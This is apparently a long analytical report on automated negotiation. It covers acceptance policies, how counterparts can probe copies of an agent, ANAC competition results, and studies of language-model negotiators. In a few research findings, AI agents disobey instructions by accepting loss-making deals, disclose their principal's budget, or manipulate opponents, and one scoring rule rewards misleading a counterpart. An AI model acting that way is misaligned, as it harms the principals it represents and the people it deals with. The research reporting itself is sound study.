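Copies of an agent all follow the same rule, so what a counterpart learns by testing one applies to the others. One human salesperson's reaction to a low offer reveals little about how the next will react. If an agent selling cars has a hidden minimum price somewhere between $5,000 and $8,000, a buyer who halves the range with each offer can find it to within $10 in nine offers. The buyer can then use that estimate in every later purchase.

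The reward for finding a weakness grows with the number of deals. If a certain wording makes an agent accept $1 instead of $5, a counterpart gains $4 by using it in one deal and $40,000 by using it in 10,000. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes how an agent can find a flaw in its counterpart's policy and build a strategy around it. It also warns that different organisations probably rely on the same commercial models without knowing it. A weakness found in one company's agent may therefore work against its competitors' agents too.

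This is a reason to choose a policy that still works when everybody knows it, such as a threshold at the fair point or the acceptance curve. A hidden minimum below the fair point serves the principal well only until somebody discovers it.

Copies create a further problem for the curve, because a buyer refused by one copy may be able to try another. If each copy makes its own random draw, the chance that at least one of them accepts $3 rises quickly:

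| Copies the buyer tries | Chance of acceptance | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | $4.98 |
| 2 | 92% | $6.42 |
| 3 | 98% | $6.83 |

A fair offer would give the buyer $5, so even one retry makes lowballing very profitable. Shrinking the deal instead of refusing doesn't help, because the buyer can get the rest from another copy. The copies need to share their records, or compute the draw from the identities of the buyer and the item so that every copy gives the same answer.

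Both solutions depend on recognising the buyer. Reid and colleagues note that reputation systems need persistent identities, since an agent could otherwise return under a new name. They also consider evidence of trustworthiness easy to manipulate in open networks with no common authority. A company could fake firmness at no cost by inventing buyers who make low offers and then refusing those offers. In the chain-store models, a price war is convincing because an ordinary chain loses money on it. A refusal is likewise convincing only if observers can check that the company gave up a real deal.

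### How many soft agents make lowballing pay?

Agents that are only slightly softer than the rest can tempt proposers too, like the pushovers from earlier, if proposers can't tell which kind they have met. In an example of Yudkowsky's, firm agents accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability. A proposer who meets only these agents expects 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. But soft agents accept $3 with 90% probability, which is worth $6.30 to the proposer. If the share of soft agents is *g*, offering $3 pays when

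(1 − *g*) × $4.90 + *g* × $6.30 > $5

This is true when *g* is above 1/14, or about 7%. The limit rises if firm agents accept less often:

| How often firm agents accept $3 | Firm agent's expected gain from a $3 offer | Share of soft agents that makes lowballing pay |
|---|---|---|
| 71.2% (the curve) | $2.14 | 1.3% |
| 70% | $2.10 | 7% |
| 65% | $1.95 | 26% |
| 60% | $1.80 | 38% |
| Never | $0 | 79% |

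Accepting low offers 65% of the time instead of 71% costs the principal 19 cents per low offer, but the population can then contain twenty times as many soft agents before lowballing becomes profitable. That protection seems worth the cost for a company that doesn't know what other agents do.

The same calculation applies when the uncertainty is about one agent. After an update, the old version's record may not predict how the new one behaves. If firm versions accept $3 with 70% probability, a counterpart has reason to offer $3 when it sees more than a 7% chance that the update made the agent soft. A company should therefore expect counterparts to test its agent after every update, even one that didn't change the acceptance rule. It could keep the rule in separate code that doesn't change with the language model, and let counterparts check that the rule is the same. An update can also help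 if the old version had a reputation for weakness, though counterparts may want to see some refusals before they believe the new one is firm.

Soft agents impose a cost on everyone else. On a $3 offer, a soft agent earns $2.70 on average and a firm one $2.10, so a principal with only a few deals does better with a soft agent. But if enough principals choose soft agents, proposers lower their offers from $5 to $3 and all the principals lose, including those with soft agents. The same problem arises when counterparts can identify the underlying model but not the company using it. A company with 1% of the model's deals pays the whole $3 for a refusal but gets only 1% of the benefit. To break even, it would need about 150 later deals across all companies, rather than the two it would need if all the deals were its own.

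### When the counterpart can get the same deal next door

A refusal hurts the counterpart only by as much as the deal was better than its next alternative. Suppose a buyer who would keep $7 after offering $3 can get a gain of $4 from another seller if the agent refuses. The curve, which ignores the other seller, still accepts 71% of the time. The buyer then expects

0.712 × $7 + 0.288 × $4 = $6.14

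The agent would have to accept less than a third of the time to bring this below the $5 from an even split of the $10.

But if fairness means splitting the gain over no deal, $5 is no longer the fair share. The buyer's disagreement payoff now includes the alternative, so the surplus is only $6 and an even split gives the agent $3. The offer that looked like a lowball is therefore fair, and an agent that keeps refusing it is holding out for a price it can no longer get because of competition.

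If the other seller would also accept $3 and is just as easy to reach, a refusal hurts only the agent's principal. If going next door costs $1, the surplus from dealing with this agent is $4 and its fair share is $2, so it should accept an offer of $3. Buyers have a reason to invent alternatives, so the agent can ask for a rival quote or check market prices before it lowers its fair point.

Alternatives have the opposite effect if the counterpart loses them by making a low offer. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rivals with better opportunities elsewhere are easier to deter because they give up those opportunities when they enter. Similarly, a supplier that must reserve a truck for one customer before negotiating has to turn away other work, so a refusal leaves it with an empty truck. A buyer who can try another seller online after a refusal keeps its alternatives, so they don't make it easier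 to deter.

### A model with responsive and unresponsive counterparts

The following model is an illustration, not a finding. An agent makes many deals over $10, and its fair share is $5. A share *L* of its counterparts are responsive: they know the agent's policy and make whatever offer is best for themselves. The rest always offer $3. Nobody has an alternative or makes a second offer. The agent can follow one of three policies:

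- If it accepts everything, responsive counterparts offer $1 and the others offer $3, so its average gain is *L* × $1 + (1 − *L*) × $3.
- If it uses the acceptance curve, responsive counterparts offer $5. It accepts the $3 offers with a probability of 5/7 (leaving out the tiny penalty), so its average gain is *L* × $5 + (1 − *L*) × $2.14.
- If it has a hard threshold at $5, it gains *L* × $5 and nothing from the others.

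| Share that responds (*L*) | Average gain, accepts everything | Average gain, curve | Average gain, threshold at $5 | Disagreement rate with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.00 | $2.14 | $0 | 29% |
| 10% | $2.80 | $2.43 | $0.50 | 26% |
| 25% | $2.50 | $2.86 | $1.25 | 21% |
| 50% | $2.00 | $3.57 | $2.50 | 14% |
| 75% | $1.50 | $4.29 | $3.75 | 7% |
| 90% | $1.20 | $4.71 | $4.50 | 3% |

The curve does better than accepting everything if *L* is above 3/17, or about 18%. The hard threshold does better only if *L* is above 3/7, or about 43%. Milgrom and Roberts's condition for a very patient firm gives the same 43%, since the threshold gains $4 on each counterpart it can deter and loses $3 on each of the rest.

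With the curve, the disagreement rate is (1 − *L*) × 2/7. The policy is the same in every row of the table, but the rate falls from 29% to 3% as more counterparts respond. Giving the agent a target for this rate would be a mistake. Suppose 30% of counterparts respond, so the agent loses 20% of its deals by following the curve, and a manager orders it to lose no more than 10%. The agent can obey only by accepting $3 six times out of seven. Responsive counterparts then expect $6 from offering $3, so they stop offering $5. If they offer $3 like everyone else, the agent loses 14% of its deals, still above the target, and its average gain falls from $3.00 to $2.57.

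A rate of zero is just as hard to interpret. An agent that accepts everything never loses a deal, and neither does an agent on the curve if every counterpart responds. The agent that accepts everything then gains $1 per deal, while the agent on the curve gains $5.

### Changing the assumptions

An agent that knows stubborn counterparts offer $3 can easily do better than accepting everything, by accepting $3 and refusing anything less. Responsive counterparts will then offer $3 too, so the agent gets $3 every time without losing a deal. The curve does better than this $3 threshold only if *L* is above 30%, and the $5 threshold does so only if *L* is above 60%.

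These limits depend on how much the stubborn counterparts offer:

| Stubborn offer | Curve beats accepting everything | Curve beats a threshold at the stubborn offer | Threshold at $5 beats a threshold at the stubborn offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | above 10% | above 10% | above 20% |
| $2 | above 16% | above 20% | above 40% |
| $3 | above 18% | above 30% | above 60% |
| $4 | above 14% | above 40% | above 80% |

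The curve earns more than a threshold set at the stubborn offer only if the fraction of counterparts who are responsive is larger than the fraction of the $10 that stubborn counterparts offer. If they offer $4, the agent should usually settle for it. If they offer $1, the agent should be firm even when few others respond. In practice, stubborn counterparts won't all offer the same amount, and the agent will have to estimate the mixture.

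Some responsive counterparts may also gamble on an offer of $3, because the curve's penalty for it is less than 2 cents. If half of them do, the curve beats accepting everything only when *L* is above 25%, and beats the threshold at $3 only when *L* is above 60%. Accepting $3 only 65% of the time would raise the penalty to 45 cents. If that leads all the responsive counterparts to offer $5, the agent beats the threshold at $3 when *L* is above just 34%.

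Counterparts also need time to learn. Suppose half of them will eventually respond to the policy, but everybody offers $3 at first. The curve earns 86 cents less per deal than a threshold at $3 while they learn, and 57 cents more per deal afterwards. It earns more overall if learning takes up less than 40% of the deals. If an update erases the agent's reputation every 1,000 deals, the curve earns more only if counterparts learn the new version's policy within about 400.

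The counterparts bear most of the cost. Over 10,000 deals with *L* at 50%, an agent on the curve refuses about 1,430 offers of $3. Its principal forgoes about $4,300 on those deals but gains $10,000 from responsive counterparts who offer $5 instead of $3, so it ends up about $5,700 better off than with a threshold at $3. The counterparts end up $20,000 worse off. The responsive ones pay half of that in higher offers, and the 1,430 whose offers the agent refused lose the other half. Some of those 1,430 may have been trying to exploit the agent, but others may have had only $3 to offer.

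## Do tough agents win automated negotiation competitions?

Research teams have entered negotiating agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. In *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) count more than 850 participants so far. The competition's results show how agents of different firmness do against each other.

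In the competition's basic format, two agents take turns making offers until one accepts or time runs out. A deal usually covers several issues, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Each agent knows its own utility from every possible deal, a number between 0 and 1, but not its counterpart's. Without a deal, both usually get zero. An agent's score is its average utility over all its negotiations, including those that end without a deal.

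### Measuring toughness

In *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) measure how far an agent gives way by its concession rate. Let *m* be the agent's utility from the worst deal it ever proposed, and *y* its utility from the counterpart's favourite deal. The concession rate is then

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *y*)

or 1 if *m* is below *y*. An agent that proposes only its own favourite deal has a rate of 0, and one that proposes its counterpart's favourite has a rate of 1.

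One of the scenarios in the 2011 final, "Nice or Die", had only three possible deals:

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A's selfish deal | 1 | 0.16 |
| Fair deal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B's selfish deal | 0.16 | 1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

If A proposes its selfish deal and later the fair one, its concession rate is 0.7/0.84, or 5/6. The measure doesn't include the offers an agent accepts, so an agent can have a low rate and still agree to a bad deal.

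Researchers compare the competitors with a few simple strategies. Hardliner always proposes its favourite deal and never concedes. Boulware concedes very little until shortly before the deadline, while Conceder makes most of its concessions early. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, Boulware and Conceder both demand 1 − *t*^(1/*e*), where *t* is the fraction of time that has passed and *e* is 0.2 for Boulware and 2 for Conceder. With *e* at 1, the demand falls at a steady rate.

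| Strategy | Demand at half time | Demand after 90% of the time | Demand at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boulware | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Linear conceder | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Conceder | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 |

### The 2011 final

Eight agents reached the 2011 final and negotiated over eight scenarios, with three minutes for each negotiation. HardHeaded won with an average score of 0.749, just ahead of Gahboninho with 0.740. Five agents scored between 0.678 and 0.686, and ValueModelAgent came last with 0.617.

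Baarslag and colleagues also ran the finalists against a linear conceder and against Hardliner:

| Agent | Concession rate against linear conceder | Concession rate against Hardliner | Score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.041 | 0.622 | 0.749 |
| Gahboninho | 0.219 | 0.907 | 0.740 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.419 | 0.987 | 0.686 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.239 | 0.667 | 0.617 |

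HardHeaded conceded less to the soft opponent than any other finalist did, but it conceded a lot to Hardliner, which never moved. Its designers had fixed its timetable of concessions in advance. A soft counterpart would usually settle before a large concession was due, and Hardliner never did. HardHeaded also estimated its counterpart's preferences from the offers it received, and among deals that were about equally good for itself, it proposed the one its counterpart seemed to like best.

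Against the linear conceder, agents got more utility the less they conceded, and concession rates accounted for 86% of the variation in utility. Against Hardliner, agents that conceded more did slightly better, because an agent could get something only by accepting Hardliner's favourite deal, but the relationship was weak (20% of the variation). In Nice or Die, accepting that deal gives the agent 0.16 instead of zero.

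Unlike an ordinary principal, a competitor has a reason to refuse the 0.16, because accepting gives a rival a score of 1 and may put that rival ahead in the ranking. A company that cares only about its own profit should be more willing to settle with a counterpart that won't concede, unless other counterparts will find out that it settled.

### When toughness pays and when a floor backfires

In Nice or Die, an agent that insists on its selfish deal to the end scores 1 if the counterpart gives in and 0 otherwise. If the fair deal guarantees the agent 0.3, insisting has the higher expected score when the counterpart gives in more than 30% of the time.

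HardHeaded averaged 0.571 in this scenario, almost twice the value of the fair deal, so it must have won its selfish deal at least 39% of the time. IAMhaggler2011, the softest finalist against the linear conceder, averaged 0.300.

ValueModelAgent was tough in a different way. It never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 to itself. This did little harm in six of the eight scenarios, because some deal was worth at least 0.77 to both sides. It averaged 0.793 over those six, second only to HardHeaded's 0.797.

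In the other two scenarios, Nice or Die and Energy, ValueModelAgent averaged 0.137 and 0.037. In Energy, an electricity distributor and a large customer bargain over how much the customer will cut its consumption at different times of day. Baarslag and colleagues measure the conflict in a scenario by how far the best compromise is from giving both sides everything, which for Energy is 0.445. A deal worth 0.7 to each side would be only 0.424 away, so no such deal existed, and ValueModelAgent was insisting on a share that its counterpart couldn't also get. If none of its deals in Energy fell below the floor, it reached a deal in at most about 5% of its negotiations there. HardHeaded averaged 0.637 in the same scenario and Gahboninho 0.682.

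So ValueModelAgent came last because its floor didn't depend on how much there was to share. A seller's agent that refuses anything below $6,500 would have the same problem with buyers who value the car at $6,400.

### Changing the mix of strategies

HardHeaded did best against soft opponents. It averaged 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011 but only 0.576 against a copy of itself, its lowest score against any finalist's strategy. As in Chicken, giving way to a tough agent worked better than imitating it. The best of the eight strategies against HardHeaded was TheNegotiator, which averaged 0.651 to HardHeaded's 0.783.

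Baarslag and colleagues asked what would happen if entrants could switch strategies after seeing the results. They considered tournaments of eight agents, each using one of the top three strategies, and looked for line-ups in which nobody would gain by switching. There were two:

- All eight agents use Gahboninho. If entrants keep making the most profitable switch, 92% of the possible line-ups lead here.
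- Six agents use HardHeaded and two use IAMhaggler2011. The other 8% lead here.

A tournament of eight HardHeaded agents would be unstable, because any one of them could raise its average from 0.576 to 0.611 by switching to IAMhaggler2011's strategy. Gahboninho averages 0.713 against itself. It first tests its counterpart, then gives up almost nothing if the counterpart concedes or tries to learn from its offers. If the counterpart is even tougher, Gahboninho gives way to limit its losses.

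When the researchers instead let two players choose from all eight strategies, no pair of strategies was stable. Players would end up cycling between Gahboninho, AgentK2 and Nice Tit-for-Tat, without ever returning to HardHeaded. Gahboninho had also won the 18-agent qualifying round, scoring 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708. The finalists could revise their agents before the final, so the change of opponents may not be the only reason the order changed.

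### How often the 2022 agents failed to agree

In 2022, the league tested whether agents could learn from earlier negotiations. Each pair of agents negotiated 50 times, each time over a new, randomly generated set of possible deals. An agent knew its counterpart's name and could save data about it. For the thesis *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) reran the competition with all 19 agents, for a total of 427,500 negotiations.

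Of these, 18.4% ended without a deal. Every failure was a waste, because both sides got zero and would have gained from any deal. The table shows six of the agents. An agent's average utility per deal is its average utility across all negotiations divided by its agreement rate.

| Agent | Rank | Agreement rate | Average utility per deal | Overall average | Counterparts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
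| ChargingBoul | 1 | 89.1% | 0.83 | 0.739 | 0.696 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 94.5% | 0.76 | 0.721 | 0.740 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 81.2% | 0.89 | 0.721 | 0.595 |
| MiCROAgent | 10 | 70.9% | 0.90 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| AgentFish | 16 | 99.7% | 0.59 | 0.590 | 0.911 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 57.4% | 0.96 | 0.551 | 0.362 |

SmartAgent got the best terms of all 19 agents and finished last. AgentFish almost always made a deal, but its counterparts took most of the value. The top four agents failed to agree in between 5% and 19% of their negotiations. (In the original competition, DreamTeam109Agent beat ChargingBoul by 0.001. The order changed in the rerun partly because one team had fixed a faulty agent.)

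The right amount of toughness also depended on how much the two sides' interests conflicted. Renting grouped the scenarios by level of conflict and found that agents reached a deal 93% of the time where conflict was low, 83% where it was moderate and 68% where it was high. DreamTeam109Agent, which tries to avoid ending without a deal once it can't get a high utility, came seventh where conflict was low and first where it was high.

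The 11 agents that learned between negotiations averaged 0.67 and the other eight averaged 0.62, even though more of the learners' negotiations failed (21% compared with 15%). Renting then reran the tournament with the agents' memories wiped after each negotiation. DreamTeam109Agent fell from third to 17th, and SmartAgent rose from last to eighth. Learning helped some agents a great deal, but it doesn't explain why ChargingBoul won, because ChargingBoul still came first without it.

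Learning from past negotiations can make an agent easier to exploit. When DreamTeam109Agent did badly against a counterpart, it accepted a wider range of deals from that counterpart the next time. SmartAgent averaged 0.92 against it and left it with 0.45. DreamTeam109Agent still finished third because it did well against most of the others, and scoring 0.45 was better than scoring nothing. To guard against this kind of exploitation, SuperAgent became friendlier towards the end of only some negotiations, chosen at random, so that counterparts couldn't count on it.

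### MiCRO, which concedes only when its counterpart does

Tournament averages are a good guide only if all opponents are equally likely. Renting therefore also considered two principals who each choose one of the 19 agents to negotiate for them, and looked for empirical Nash equilibria. These equilibria are based on simulated payoffs and cover only the agents tested.

There are two equilibria in which both principals always choose the same agent. In one, both choose SuperAgent, a learner, and average 0.767. In the other, both choose MiCRO, which doesn't learn, and average 0.820. If one principal uses MiCRO, the other does best by using it too, because the next-best choice, ChargingBoul, averages 0.764 against it.

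In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) describe the rule:

1. Before the talks, the agent lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
2. At each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made and how many different offers it has received.
3. If it has made no more than it has received, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
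4. It never proposes a deal that is worse for it than no deal.
5. It accepts an offer if that offer is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is now willing to propose.

Suppose the car buyer and seller from the earlier examples both follow this rule. The seller starts at $8,000 and the buyer at $5,000. Each moves $100 whenever the other does, and they settle at $6,500. If the buyer keeps repeating $5,000 instead, the seller goes down to $7,900 and stops. The buyer gains nothing by being stubborn, but the sale fails.

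MiCRO only has to rank the deals, so it needs neither a model of its counterpart nor a fair point. But it counts every new offer as one concession, however small. If one side has many deals it likes almost equally, it can make many new offers while giving up little utility, and a MiCRO agent will match them even if it gives up more with each step. This seldom mattered much in the 2022 scenarios. In about a third of them, two MiCRO agents would have agreed on the deal with the largest total utility. Renting leaves open whether real negotiations are so well balanced, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues stress that MiCRO is meant as a benchmark for other strategies, not for practical use.

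MiCRO came only tenth in Renting's rerun because it did badly with some agents. Against ProcrastinAgent, it averaged 0.104 and ProcrastinAgent averaged 0.085, so the two can't have made many deals. MiCRO waits for its counterpart to move, and a counterpart that saves its concessions for the last seconds may leave it no time to respond. MiCRO came ninth in the official 2022 results and second of 15 in 2023.

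With three or more parties, an agent also has to decide whose concessions to match. If two agents each matched whichever counterpart had conceded most, they would keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third agent benefited. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues recommend matching whichever counterpart has conceded least. In their tests, this strategy beat the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions, whose negotiations each involved three agents.

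### The 2025 leagues

In 2025, one central agent negotiated with several counterparts in turn, and its score depended on the combination of deals it reached. In one scenario, a job hunter talks to several employers and only the best offer counts. Once the job hunter has an offer worth 0.7, that offer is the disagreement payoff for all remaining talks. The job hunter loses nothing by refusing 0.6 from the next employer, so an agent can be much firmer than in a single negotiation.

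Two agents, RUFL and SAC Agent, tied for first place with a score of 0.399. RUFL estimated its chances of getting various later deals, while SAC Agent ignored later deals and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose how fast to concede. Aydoğan and colleagues report no agreement rates, so the results don't show whether the winners walked away more often than the other agents.

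In a separate league, an agent could win without bargaining hard. Agents in this league run factories that buy from and sell to each other. They pay penalties if they can't honour fixed outside contracts, so a failed negotiation can cost them more than the lost deal. In the simpler of the league's two tracks, three agents tied for the win with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896. One of them, AlmostEqualAgent, tried to share the surplus proportionally and reach agreement quickly. Another concentrated on avoiding losses.

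### Are the zeros of 2026 failed deals?

The 2026 league scored agents on more than the deals they reached, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026). The first part of an agent's score was its advantage, which was its gain over having no deal, as a share of the largest gain it could have made. The two agents also split one extra point, and the one that estimated the other's preferences more accurately got the larger part, so an agent could gain by misleading the other side. If the talks failed, an agent's advantage was zero, but it could still get part of the extra point.

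In test runs that ANAC (2026) published between March and May, some agents had high average scores but often scored zero. Boulware came first of five agents in one run, with an average of 5,075. At least a quarter of its scores were zero, and at least another quarter were 10,000, its maximum.

Many of those zeros are probably deals in which the other side took all the surplus, rather than negotiations that failed because Boulware held out too long. The tables don't record whether a negotiation ended in a deal, and an agent also has an advantage of zero if it agrees to a deal worth no more to it than its disagreement payoff. Conceder gives way early and should rarely fail to agree, yet at least a quarter of its scores were also zero in seven of the nine runs with results.

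Later runs had about 40 agents, and most of them rarely or never scored zero. In ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results*, from before the final, ChangAgent led with an average of 5,154, and about three quarters of its scores were at least 2,620. It may still have often failed to agree, because the scoring seems to have changed. The default agent's highest score was close to 10,000 in the spring runs but exactly 5,000 in the later ones, which would make sense if 10,000 now stood for two points and the default agent earned none of the extra one. An agent that made no deal but got half of the extra point would then score 2,500, and many agents had about a quarter of their scores at or below roughly that number. We therefore can't tell from either set of tables how often the leading agents burned surplus.

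The later tables do show some agents making deals they should have refused. Agent360's lowest score was −18,800, and a score can be negative only if the agent agreed to a deal worth less to it than no deal.

### Choosing an agent for a different pool

A company can't assume that its counterparts will resemble the entrants in a competition. Using the 2022 results, Renting calculated which agent would have won each of the more than half a million possible tournaments among two or more of the 19 agents. Every agent won some of them, and ChargingBoul won about two thirds of those that included it.

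A small change in the mix of opponents can reverse which of two agents is the better choice. Suppose a principal must choose between MiCRO and ChargingBoul, and will face only MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent. MiCRO averages 0.820 against itself and 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent, while ChargingBoul averages 0.764 against MiCRO and 0.490 against ProcrastinAgent. In this example, MiCRO is the better choice only if fewer than about one in eight opponents is a ProcrastinAgent.

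The competitions also give agents little chance to profit from a reputation. In 2011, agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. In 2013, they could save data, but they didn't know whom they were facing. In 2022, agents could remember each counterpart, and Tjaronchery10Agent tried to use this to force opponents to accept bad deals. It conceded nothing in its first three meetings with each opponent and softened after that only if this hadn't worked, and it finished 17th.

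That is weak evidence against building a reputation, because an agent in the 2022 league could learn only from its own negotiations. When Tjaronchery10Agent refused an offer from one opponent, the other 17 did not see it. It bore the full loss from each refusal and could make up that loss only with the same opponent, in at most 49 later meetings. The 2026 rules leave even less room for a reputation, since agents may not save anything between negotiations.

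## Do language-model negotiators refuse too little or too much?

Agents in the ANAC leagues follow rules their programmers wrote, such as MiCRO's rule of conceding only when its counterpart does. A language model usually has no explicit acceptance rule. Its principal describes the deal and the goal in words, and how often the model refuses depends on its training, its instructions and what the counterpart writes. It can accept deals it should have improved or refused, or lose deals that would have benefited its principal.

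### Cautious offers and greedy ones

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and either of the other two can accept.

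The researchers had 216 Americans play 144 games. They then replayed the same starting positions with May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent uses the trades other players have accepted and refused to work out which values they could have, then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. The table shows the three-colour games.

| Players | Share of possible surplus | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received |
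|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

The Bayesian agents asked for a lot, and the other players often refused. GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it received, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People mostly proposed one-for-one swaps. In the two-colour games, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, although its instructions were never to propose a trade that lost money.

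The Bayesian agents were greedy when they proposed, but they accepted every trade that gained them anything, however small. They refused only when the proposer had misjudged what they valued, and a refusal did little harm because the players could try another trade on the next turn. No player in these groups refused in order to get better offers, so the results don't show that tough agents beat soft ones.

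Each group also contained only one kind of player, so when one copy of GPT-4o gives away chips, another copy receives them and is probably just as generous on its own turn. Qian and colleagues warn that a more aggressive counterpart could exploit this habit, but they didn't test that possibility.

### Same model, different instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 competition, run by researchers at MIT, in which 278 participants wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences between agents came from their instructions.

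In the first round, agents negotiated the price of a used table and reached a deal 75% of the time. In the final round, they agreed on the price of a chair 68% of the time, on an employment contract 69% of the time and on a rental contract 63% of the time. Deal rates varied widely between agents, from 39% to 87% for the rental contract and from 9% to 96% for the table.

The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own interests). The same instructions could score high on both.

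Warm agents reached more deals. In the employment and rental exercises, they earned less from each deal but more overall, because fewer of their talks failed. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal and claimed more value overall in the price negotiations, but more of their talks failed. One of the agents that claimed the most value did so partly by manipulating its opponents, who rated the experience poorly.

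Failing to agree lost agents many points in the rental exercise. An agent scored 500 points if the talks failed, and the average score over all negotiations was about 1,900. Since 63% of negotiations ended in a deal, the average deal must have been worth about 2,720 points to each side. If every deal were worth that much, an agent that reached a deal in 39% of its negotiations would create an average of about 2,730 points for the two sides together, and one that reached a deal in 87% would create about 4,870. The actual extremes were 2,708 and 4,891, so agents seem to have differed in how much value they created almost entirely because they differed in how often they agreed.

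The average agent in this exercise gained about 2,220 points more from a deal than from no deal. If tougher instructions cut its deal rate from 63% to 53%, it would have to gain about 19% more from each remaining deal to break even. Many of the participants' agents were probably too stubborn by this standard, since the warmer ones did better.

The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The organisers also scored agents on how quickly they finished and how satisfied their counterparts were, which gave participants a reason to write agreeable agents. Even so, participants who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant after seeing their first results.

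### Deals the agent should have refused

An agent also refuses too little when it accepts a deal that is worse for its principal than no deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses for imaginary consumers and merchants. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to models from early 2025 such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, across 50 products.

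Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers set the buyer's budget at one of five levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest level, no worthwhile deal existed, because any price would be above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. A high deal rate therefore doesn't indicate success in this experiment.

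Some agents closed those deals anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did so in about 6% of cases in either role. The stronger models did so less often. OpenAI's o4-mini exceeded its budget 3% of the time and sold below cost 0.3% of the time.

Agents with large budgets made a subtler mistake. They were told to get the lowest possible price, but they treated the budget as a guide to what was acceptable and tended to accept once the price was below it. Buyers' average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget.

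The same experiment produced agents that refused too much. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many deals at thin margins, while GPT-4o-mini earned the most per sale but completed too few. GPT-4.1 avoided both problems and made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. o3 got the best prices of the nine models as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average and so made less total profit than GPT-4.1. This resembles the result for the ANAC agents that got excellent terms but finished low. Weaker buyers sometimes kept haggling until the 30-round limit after the seller had named its final price.

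The soft agent lost more as a seller than as a buyer. Zhu and colleagues compared prices on 39 deals that every pair they studied had completed. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, paid 14% less when buying from GPT-3.5 than when buying from a copy of itself. When GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid only 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

### Newer models almost always agree

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which are about a year old. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay in total. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

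In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. The three strongest models agreed every time and never accepted a contract that lost money for their principal. The three weakest agreed 96.8% of the time, but in 19.2% of their negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money, despite instructions to refuse.

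One of those weaker models was GPT-4o-mini, which all the MIT agents had used. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations failed, so GPT-4o-mini must have reached a deal in at least 90% of its 240, even if it was involved in every failure. The MIT agents reached a deal 63 to 75% of the time. The negotiations differed in other ways too, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But the MIT agents all faced the same exercises and opponents, and the spread among them shows that instructions alone can make this model very agreeable or very stubborn.

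Liang and Xu's agents almost always reached agreement, but they refused early offers too often. The researchers told them that each extra round would shrink their gains, by 10% in some cases and by up to 60% in others. In theory, rational agents would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. Including losses from delay, they lost about a third of the surplus. The strongest models took more rounds than the weak ones. Even when a buyer's gains shrank by 60% a round, the talks lasted 2.63 rounds on average.

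This loss was mostly hypothetical, since a round between two language models takes seconds. It would be real if a manager had to approve every offer or if the goods were losing value. A company in that position can't rely on telling its agent that delay reduces the value of a deal, because these agents had the exact figure for that loss and still delayed.

### Who gets the larger share?

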